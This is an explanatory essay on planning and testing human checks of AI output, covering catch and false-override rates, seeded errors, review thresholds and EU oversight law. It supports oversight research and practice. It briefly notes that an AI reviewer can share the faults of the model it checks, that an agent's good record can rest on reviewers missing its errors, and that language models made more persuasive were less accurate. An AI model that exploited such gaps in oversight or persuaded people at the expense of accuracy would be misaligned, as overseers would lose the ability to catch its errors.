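Before building a routing system, a team can test whether its experts have useful information that isn't in the model's inputs. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for this. The test starts by assuming that the experts have no such information, so their judgement doesn't help predict the outcome of a case beyond what those inputs already provide.

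Suppose two patients with stomach bleeding have the same test results and medical history on file. A doctor admits one and sends the other home, and it later turns out that only one of them needed hospital care. If the doctor had no information beyond the file, they would admit the right patient in about half of such pairs. Luck would produce 65 or more correct choices in 100 pairs only about 0.2% of the time, so it would be a poor explanation for a result that good. In practice, the paired patients are similar but not identical, so poor matching can make a doctor seem to know more than they do.

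Alur and colleagues used the test to compare emergency doctors with a common risk score for this kind of bleeding. They argue that their results support having experts work with an algorithm even when the algorithm is much more accurate.

Passing the test is necessary for people to improve on the model, but not sufficient. The doctors' extra information may be mixed with so much noise that letting them override the score does more harm than good. The organisation also needs a way to use the information, such as a form on which the doctor records what the file leaves out. Radiologists' attempts to combine an AI prediction with their own reading show how hard it can be to do this in one's head.

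The test also requires that the decision not affect the outcome. If the doctor's treatment changes the patient's outcome, the choice of treatment can predict that outcome even if the doctor has no special insight. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change how students do. It tests whether an adviser's actions predict differences in students' later results that administrative records don't explain. A positive result suggests that advisers may be using information the records lack, but it could also mean that their help works equally well for everyone.

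### Spreading a budget over many tasks

An organisation that uses AI for dozens of tasks also has to decide how much human checking each one gets, often before it knows where the AI is unreliable. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed budget of human labels while learning which tasks need them. The method is designed to estimate an accurate average for each task, such as the share of customer reviews that complain about delivery, and does not correct individual cases.

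It builds on an existing technique that uses a small number of human labels to correct the AI's average:

estimate = AI's average over all cases + average of (human label − AI prediction) on the labelled cases

An AI might classify 30% of 10,000 reviews as complaints. If people label 200 of those reviews and find that the AI overcounts complaints by 5 percentage points, the corrected estimate is 25%. A refined version of this method gives the AI's predictions a weight between 0 and 1. If the predictions are useless, the weight falls to 0 and the estimate relies only on the human labels.

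In this method, a task is difficult if human labels still vary a lot after allowing for the AI's prediction. An AI that marks every essay exactly 5 points too high is easy to correct, because a few labels reveal the pattern. One that is sometimes 20 points too high and sometimes 20 too low needs many more. If A is the variance that remains, w the importance of the task and c the cost of a label, the best number of labels for each task is proportional to:

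√(w × A ÷ c)

Suppose two tasks are equally important and equally expensive to label, and the variance of each task's estimate is A divided by its number of labels. If A is 4 for the first task and 1 for the second, the first should get twice as many labels. With 300 labels in total, the two variances then add up to 4/200 + 1/100 = 0.030, compared with 0.033 for an equal split.

Nobody knows A at the start, so the method estimates it from the labels as they come in. It gives the next label to the task where it expects the largest improvement for the money, which is w × A ÷ (c × n²) for a task that already has n labels. With 10 labels each, the first task scores 0.04 and the second 0.01. Early estimates of A can be too low by chance, which would leave a difficult task with too few labels, so the method uses a value near the top of the plausible range until it has more data.

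In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5%. The hardest question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest, but it needed only about three times as many labels because the number needed grows with the square root of difficulty. An equal split was therefore fairly good. The savings should be larger when tasks also differ in importance and cost. In scenarios that Ye and colleagues constructed to vary all three, the error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split.

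A team planning human checks could use the same method to estimate the AI's error rate on each component, giving more weight to components where errors do more harm. But the method treats the average human label as the truth. If the labellers all tend to miss confident errors, the estimated error rate will be too low no matter how many labels the team buys.

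## How can a plan for human checks be tested before deployment?

A team can test its plan for human checks before anyone depends on it. The test has to cover the AI system and the reviewers together, because an AI's accuracy alone doesn't show how many of its errors people will catch. One workable procedure has seven steps:

1. List the components of the task, using interviews, observation and samples of the AI's output.
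2. Estimate how often the AI gets each component wrong.
3. Measure the catch rate and false override rate of the people who would do the checking, with the screens and time they would really have.
4. Put a price on each kind of mistake and on the reviewers' minutes.
5. Assign a person to the components where a check is worth its cost, and use software where a fixed rule settles the answer.
6. Try out the whole workflow on new cases.
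7. Repeat the measurements when the AI model changes.

The AI's error rate needs to be measured on each component because it can vary widely within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems without human intervention, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Both estimates cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

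Reviewers would therefore find more than three times as many failures per 100 tasks in the serving code as in the monitoring. But some of those failures may be obvious without a reviewer, since an agent that gets stuck and asks for help presumably counts as failing.

### An invented insurance claim

Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to handle home water damage claims. The system reads the fields on the claim form, judges whether unusual circumstances affect the cover, such as a house standing empty all winter, flags possible fraud, and calculates the payment. A claims handler could check any of these steps. All figures in this example are invented.

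| Component | AI's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 claims | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 claims | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the fields | 1% | 50% | 1% | 5 | 9.9 | −0.5 points |
| Judging unusual circumstances | 15% | 60% | 4% | 90 | 34 | +5.6 points |
| Flagging fraud | 10% | 30% | 8% | 30 | 72 | −4.2 points |

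The last column comes from the earlier formula. Checking the fields does harm even though the handler catches half of the misread ones.

The payment isn't in the table because it follows a fixed rule, such as the cost of repairs minus the excess, up to the policy's limit. Software can recalculate it exactly, so a human check would only take time and introduce typing mistakes.

If accuracy were all that mattered, the handler should check only the unusual circumstances. The effect on whole claims is easy to work out if mistakes on different components are unrelated and the payment calculation is always right:

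| What the handler checks | Claims with no mistakes |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.7% |
| All three components | 76.6% |
| Only unusual circumstances | 80.7% |

Checking everything takes the most time and hardly improves the results, because the handler introduces mistakes on fields and fraud that cancel most of the gain.

### Adding harms and minutes

The result for fraud can change once the insurer considers what each mistake costs. Suppose paying a fraudulent claim costs £5,000 and investigating an honest customer costs £100. Of the 30 errors the handler corrects, 10 are frauds the AI missed and 20 are honest claims it flagged. Of the 72 correct answers the handler wrongly overturns, 2 are frauds the AI had flagged and 70 are honest claims it had cleared.

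- Harm prevented: 10 × £5,000 + 20 × £100 = £52,000
- Harm caused: 2 × £5,000 + 70 × £100 = £17,000

The check prevents £35,000 more harm than it causes per 1,000 claims. If it takes six minutes per claim and the handler costs £30 an hour, the time costs £3,000. The insurer is £32,000 better off, even though the check lowers accuracy by 4.2 points.

This depends on which correct answers the handler wrongly overrides. If 9 of the 72 were real frauds, the harm caused would rise to £51,300, and the check would cost more than it saved. The catch rate and the false override rate would stay the same. A team therefore needs to record missed problems and false alarms separately.

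A check that raises accuracy can also take too much time to be worthwhile. If a handler takes 15 minutes to judge unusual circumstances, reviewing 1,000 claims costs £7,500 and yields 56 more correct judgements. The check is worthwhile only if a wrong judgement costs more than about £134.

### How an early error spreads

Imagine a pipe burst on 3 March and the customer's policy ended on 5 March, but the AI reads the date of the damage as 8 March. It classifies the claim as not covered and calculates a payment of zero. The software check finds nothing wrong, because zero is the correct payment for a claim that isn't covered. A handler who reviews the circumstances will probably agree that the claim isn't covered, unless the original form is on the screen.

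The handler's errors spread in the same way as the AI's, and this handler wrongly changes about twice as many fields as they correct. The spread therefore makes the check more harmful, unless the handler's mistakes are less damaging than the AI's.

A better plan would have software compare the names, dates and policy numbers with the insurer's records and send the handler only the forms that conflict. Suppose the software picks out 20 forms in every 1,000, including 8 of the 10 that the AI misread. With the same two rates, the handler would correct 4 errors and spoil about 0.1 correct readings, compared with correcting 5 and spoiling 9.9 when checking all 1,000 forms.

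The team should test each later component with correct inputs to see how well it works by itself, and again with the earlier steps' actual outputs to see how well it will work in use.

### Comparing three arrangements

In the most informative test, the AI alone, a person alone, and the AI with a person checking all handle the same cases. Comparing the AI's results with and without the check shows whether the check helps, and the results for people alone help explain why.

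If handlers working alone correctly decide many of the cases the AI gets wrong, but approve the AI's errors in those cases when they see its answer, they have the necessary knowledge and are relying on the AI too much. The insurer could then ask for their judgement before showing them the AI's. If handlers also get those cases wrong alone, redesigning the screen is unlikely to help much, and they may need more information or training.

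Handlers shouldn't see the same claim twice, because they may remember it. The insurer could randomly split the handlers into two groups. One group would handle the first 200 claims without the AI and check the AI's work on the next 200, while the other group would do the reverse.

The team also needs reference answers it can trust. Specialists could produce them by spending longer on each claim, with the full file and without knowing which answer came from the AI. If the reference answers came from the same kind of hurried check that handlers do, errors that handlers usually miss would count as correct, and the catch rate would look too high.

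### How many errors does the test need?

The precision of a catch rate depends on how many errors the reviewers see. For a 95% confidence interval:

errors needed = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) ÷ m²

Here r is the expected catch rate and m is the acceptable margin. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 errors. To find that many, the insurer would need about 640 ordinary claims at an error rate of 15%, or about 9,600 at 1%.

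The team also needs a large sample to estimate the false override rate, in this case because small differences in the rate matter. When the AI reads 99% of forms correctly and the handler catches half of its errors, the check adds as many errors as it removes if the false override rate is about 0.5%. To estimate a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point, the team would need about 1,500 correct readings.

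These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Ninety-six errors from six badly scanned forms, or from one careless handler, provide much less information than 96 spread over many forms and handlers.

### Seeded errors

The insurer can avoid reviewing 9,600 forms by placing known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in the work and counting how many the handlers find. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitor radar or inspect industrial goods.

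Airports use seeded errors every day in a system called *threat image projection*. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the security officer reports the threat and tells the officer the result. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), officers at one European airport found 88% of these threats. At many airports, officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

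One officer may see too few projected threats for a reliable estimate of their performance. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling the data and using a large collection of threats representative of what officers need to find.

Seeded threats don't always look real. For the 2022 study, 51 officers rated 600 of the images, and 34% appeared to contain a visual fault or an implausible scene. In some, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide one. If officers learn to look for such signs, they may do well on the test and still miss real weapons.

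The same research group later measured how much this matters. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 officers search the images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other objects were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through objects were not. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% if no threats had been badly aligned. The difference is small, so these faults don't make the measurements useless. The study can't show whether the stored threats resemble what a real attacker would bring.

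A team can test a plan by planting errors in AI work and measuring how many the checkers catch. If the team invents the errors, it will tend to choose ones that are easy to imagine, such as a date in the wrong century. Errors that the AI made in earlier trials are more realistic, but the team can reuse only those that somebody found, which leaves out the ones that are hardest to find. The catch rate for planted errors is therefore probably higher than the rate for real ones, and the team should compare it with the catch rate for real errors found in a careful audit.

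### Do reviewers behave differently during a test?

People find more errors when errors are common, so a test that contains many of them will overstate how well people check ordinary work. Threats appeared in 25% of the images that Riz à Porta and colleagues used, far more often than in real luggage. If the insurer put errors in a quarter of its test forms, it would learn little about how handlers perform when 1% of forms contain an error.

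Airports continually add fake threats to X-ray images during normal screening, which is meant to keep officers alert as well as measure their performance. An insurer could likewise keep seeding errors in claims after the trial, provided its software restored the correct value before each claim went any further. If it seeded errors only during the trial, it should expect the catch rate to fall afterwards.

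Reviewers who know about the test may also try harder or become stricter. They may then catch more errors but also spoil more correct answers, so the team should measure false overrides over the same period. It would be reasonable to tell handlers that seeded errors will appear but not where. Keeping the test secret might produce more natural behaviour at first, but handlers would soon find out and might resent it.

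Session length could also matter. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU limits officers to 20 minutes of screening at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. A trial should last as long as the handlers' normal stretches of work, because a short one can't show whether their attention fades.

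### Testing the AI and its reviewers as one system

Once a team has chosen its checks, it needs to know whether the complete system is good enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for AI agents. The team sets a target for the share of cases that must end up right, then looks for the cheapest review rule that meets it. If people review the cases on which the agent is least confident:

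share right = share accepted × accuracy on those + share reviewed × success rate of review

The success rate of review is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, so it depends on how often the agent was right on those cases, as well as on the reviewers' catch rate and false override rate.

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target.

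Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, but needed different amounts of review to meet a target of 76%:

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases that people must review | Lowest success rate of review that still passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. But comparisons at a single target are rough, because the team can't set thresholds precisely for systems that report only a few levels of confidence. One system used five levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

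Some plans that had looked good enough also failed the test on new cases. With people reviewing 10.9% of its cases, GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%. Across a range of targets, 46% of thresholds passed when the researchers aimed exactly at the target in the first half, compared with 95% when they aimed five points higher. A team should therefore leave a margin when it chooses its checks.

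A team using this method can measure how often reviewers get cases right, but in this study nobody reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed a rate of 90%, which seems optimistic. If Sonnet 5 was about as accurate on both halves of the data, their figures imply that it was right on roughly 46% of the cases that would go to a person. To get 90% of those cases right, reviewers would have to correct more than 80% of its errors and leave all its right answers unchanged. The education experts in the *EduPanel* test noticed only 44% of the errors planted for them.

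The last column of the table is more useful because it shows what a hospital's reviewers would have to achieve, which the hospital can test. To reach a success rate of 67.7% with Sonnet 5, reviewers would have to correct about 40% of its errors if they introduced no new errors, and somewhat more if they did.

The 76% target is also modest. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases, even with the assumed success rate of 90%. An organisation that needs high accuracy may find no division of the work good enough until the AI or the review improves.

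### Writing the plan down

A plan can pass its tests and still fail because nobody is sure who should act. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting oversight, with sections on the task, the oversight and the process that overseers follow. The invented insurer might fill it in like this for the check on unusual circumstances:

| Section | What to describe | The insurer's entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
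| Task | Goals and risks, the AI's known weaknesses, the people and organisation involved | Decide whether the policy covers the damage. The AI often misjudges empty houses. |
| Oversight | Its purpose, the tools, the overseers' skills and authority, limits on time and staff | A handler sees the form and the policy, has 15 minutes and can change the decision. |
| Process | How overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene | The handler judges each claim first, then sees the AI's decision. Disputed claims go to a supervisor. |

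A team fills in the oversight and process sections separately for checks on individual cases, longer-term monitoring of the system, and compliance with laws and contracts. The oversight section also covers measurable results, such as a lower error rate, so the measured catch rate and false override rate would fit well there, along with the date and model version.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling it in revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and each might leave a problem to the other, so the researchers concluded that the two roles needed clearer definitions. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

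### Repeating the test

Not every change requires a completely new test. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish these cases:

- If only the target or the costs change, the team can recalculate the plan from its existing records.
- If the definition of a right answer changes, the team can rescore the saved work, provided the records contain enough information.
- If the model, its tools or the kinds of case change, the team has to run the agent again and repeat the test.

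The team should also measure the catch rate and false override rate again after any change to the reviewers or to what they see on the screen.

Measurements can become outdated quickly. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the agents may not have improved that much. Either way, someone planning checks can no longer rely on the old error rate.

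The insurer's check on unusual circumstances, for example, would start to lower accuracy if an update cut the AI's error rate from 15% to 5% and the handler's two rates stayed the same.

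## Should a person stay where checking adds no accuracy?

If an update made the insurer's AI system so accurate that the handler's check did more harm than good, the insurer might still want a person involved. Somebody should answer for the decision, and the customer may be entitled to be heard by a person. Staff also need to keep their skills in case the system fails, and an AI reviewer may share the faults of the AI it reviews. But most of these reasons don't require a person to approve every case.

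### Answering for decisions and hearing objections

Someone accountable for a decision has to explain it and correct it if it is wrong, but doesn't need to have checked it beforehand. The head of a claims department can answer for 100,000 decisions without reading them all if she can find out how the system made them, change its rules and pay compensation. A handler with 15 seconds per claim and no access to the file can do none of this. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Accountability is therefore a good reason to put someone with real power in charge of the system, but not to have a person sign off each decision.

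The claim to be heard belongs to the person the decision affects. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, links the EU's limits on automated decisions to human dignity, because those limits protect people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". Someone who loses a housing benefit may value explaining their situation to a person who can understand it, even if the decision doesn't change.

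A clerk who approves the AI's decision without speaking to the claimant doesn't give the claimant a hearing. Reviewing 1,000 decisions for three minutes each takes 50 hours, which is enough time to give 50 people who object an hour each. Appeals miss some cases, since some people are too ill or confused to object, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too high. Appeals are therefore a better way to give people a hearing than to find errors.

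### Keeping skills and catching shared faults

People can take over from a failed system only if they can still do the work. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes a European Parliament opinion warning that people in the loop can "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". Since approving an AI's answers gives little practice at producing them, the risk of losing skills is a reason to have staff do some cases by hand, not to have them review all of the AI's work. How much practice is worthwhile depends on how long the organisation could wait for the system to come back. Staff need more of it in an emergency department, which can't wait a day, than at an insurer, which probably can.

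A test of today's system may not show how much a person would improve accuracy after something has gone wrong. A model's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another model's, so a person may notice a fault that an AI reviewer shares. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

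Having a person check a random sample can provide some protection for little work. Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate to 20%, and an AI reviewer with the same fault passes everything. A person who examines 20 random cases and notices only half of the errors has an 88% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the person only flags cases for a second look, a mistaken objection wastes some time but doesn't change a correct answer. Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. If the fault affected one case in 1,000, the same check would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

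### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in education, credit scoring and asylum. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
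- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee them.

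None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, and safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

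Other systems already in use before the first two dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that keeps an old credit-scoring system unchanged may therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (*Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their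 side and contest the decision.

Adding a person doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. The test was whether the final loan decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if someone at the lender had formal power to decide differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision under Article 22.

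A European Commission proposal may change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

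### Does either law require evidence that oversight works?

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum catch rate and specifies no test. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will just tell overseers that automation bias exists. They argue that this shouldn't be enough, because a requirement for effective oversight means little if nobody assesses whether the measures work.

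Proving a failure in court would be hard. A single approved error doesn't show that the reviewer relied too much on the AI, because it usually takes many decisions to establish a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of review, for example by looking for decisions made suspiciously fast. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement might be the best standard, but doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Planting known errors among the cases under review could make such tests cheaper.

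Article 22 doesn't require evidence of accuracy either. Its test is whether a person really influences the decision. A loan officer who reverses one score in five at random has plenty of influence but probably makes the decisions worse.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by giving false reassurance. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

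Michigan's unemployment agency could have used this defence, because a person had reviewed some of its fraud system's many false accusations.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can perform the oversight it plans. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

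This puts the burden on the organisation that can run the tests, which seems right. But an agency that drops an algorithm for lack of evidence usually goes back to human decisions, and often nobody has measured how accurate those are either. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm show that dropping one can be a mistake. The fairest test would compare the agency's current way of deciding with the proposed one.

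### Does real review cancel the time saved?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that general-purpose AI makes the problem worse. With an older tool, such as one that scores the risk of reoffending, the officer and the tool do different jobs. The tool produces a score of known accuracy, and the officer decides whether that score makes sense given facts the tool doesn't have.

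When a language model summarises evidence or writes an assessment for a police officer, it does analysis the officer would otherwise do. To find an error in that analysis, the officer must either already know the right analysis, which makes the AI unnecessary, or work it out, which means doing the work again. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the full time savings and meaningful review.

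Checking an AI system's work takes up some of the time the system saves, and how much depends on what the officer is checking. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to read a long witness statement and 30 minutes to summarise it. If an AI system writes the summary, an officer who wants to know whether it left anything out still has to read the statement, so the system saves at most 30 of the 90 minutes. Checking only the names, dates and times in the summary might take 10 minutes, saving 80, but the officer would miss a threat that the summary omitted.

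Relins and Birks also think how well a model writes is a poor guide to whether it is right. They cite experiments on nearly 77,000 people by Hackenburg and others, in which training and prompting that made language models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can evaluate it on particular policing tasks and have enough results to show how it behaves. They want the evidence first because a force will find it hard to withdraw a system once its staff and budget depend on it.

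Such evidence seems possible to collect for a single task. A force that wants summaries of witness statements doesn't need to measure accuracy over an unlimited range of outputs, which Relins and Birks say nobody can do. Experienced officers could take 200 old statements, list the facts that a summary of each must contain, and count how many the AI leaves out. Relins and Birks themselves call their condition for ending the pause achievable.

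### Giving people a different job

The main reply to these criticisms is that people can do something more useful than approve outputs one by one. Gaube and colleagues, for example, describe a hospital compliance officer who acts on patients' reports by ordering developers to retrain a model.

The insurer could similarly move its handlers from single claims to rules and audits. The handlers could define when a house counts as empty, examine 50 such claims a month and hear appeals. Correcting the rule would improve decisions on all later claims, but the audits would have to continue because a mistake in the rule would affect them all.

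The Singapore Consensus takes a similar approach to AI agents. Since people can't approve every action in a long task, Bengio and colleagues recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. People might approve some actions beforehand and review others in batches. An agent that proves reliable would need fewer approvals. They cite Singapore's own framework for agents, which calls for approval at high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set.

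Relaxing approvals as an agent builds a good record, while keeping them for high-stakes steps, is more realistic than constant approval, but it has two weaknesses. An agent can earn a good record because its reviewers miss its errors, so a careful audit should confirm the record before anyone relaxes the approvals. It can also be hard to tell which steps are high-stakes. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to act on a concern about someone's safety.

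### Which questions can evidence settle?

Some disagreements about oversight are about facts, some are about values, and many involve both. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, so the result fails. Anyone can check that calculation, but whether the selection was actually unfair is a legal and moral judgement, and the overseer may reasonably disagree with the provider's rule.

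In court, there may be no independent right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. Measuring how often judges catch errors in an AI system's rulings would therefore require treating some other court's decisions as correct.

The reasons for keeping a person also combine the two kinds of question:

| Reason | What evidence can show | What remains a choice |
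| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone should be answerable | Whether that person can find faults and correct them | Who should bear the blame and the cost |
| People should be heard | Who manages to appeal, and whether they feel that anyone listened | Whether they are owed a hearing that makes decisions slower or less accurate |
| Staff should keep their skills | How fast skills fade, and how much practice prevents it | How much delay to accept now for safety in a rare emergency |
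| AI reviewers may share faults | How often people notice what AI reviewers miss | How much to spend on guarding against a failure that may never happen |

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to put human autonomy first, even if that means some human error. Evidence can't show that this choice is wrong, but it can show how many errors result. In the earlier break-even table, the hypothetical reviewer checking an AI system that is right 99% of the time caused about 26 extra wrong decisions per 1,000. A parliament could decide that having a person make the final decision justifies those errors, but the people affected by them might disagree.
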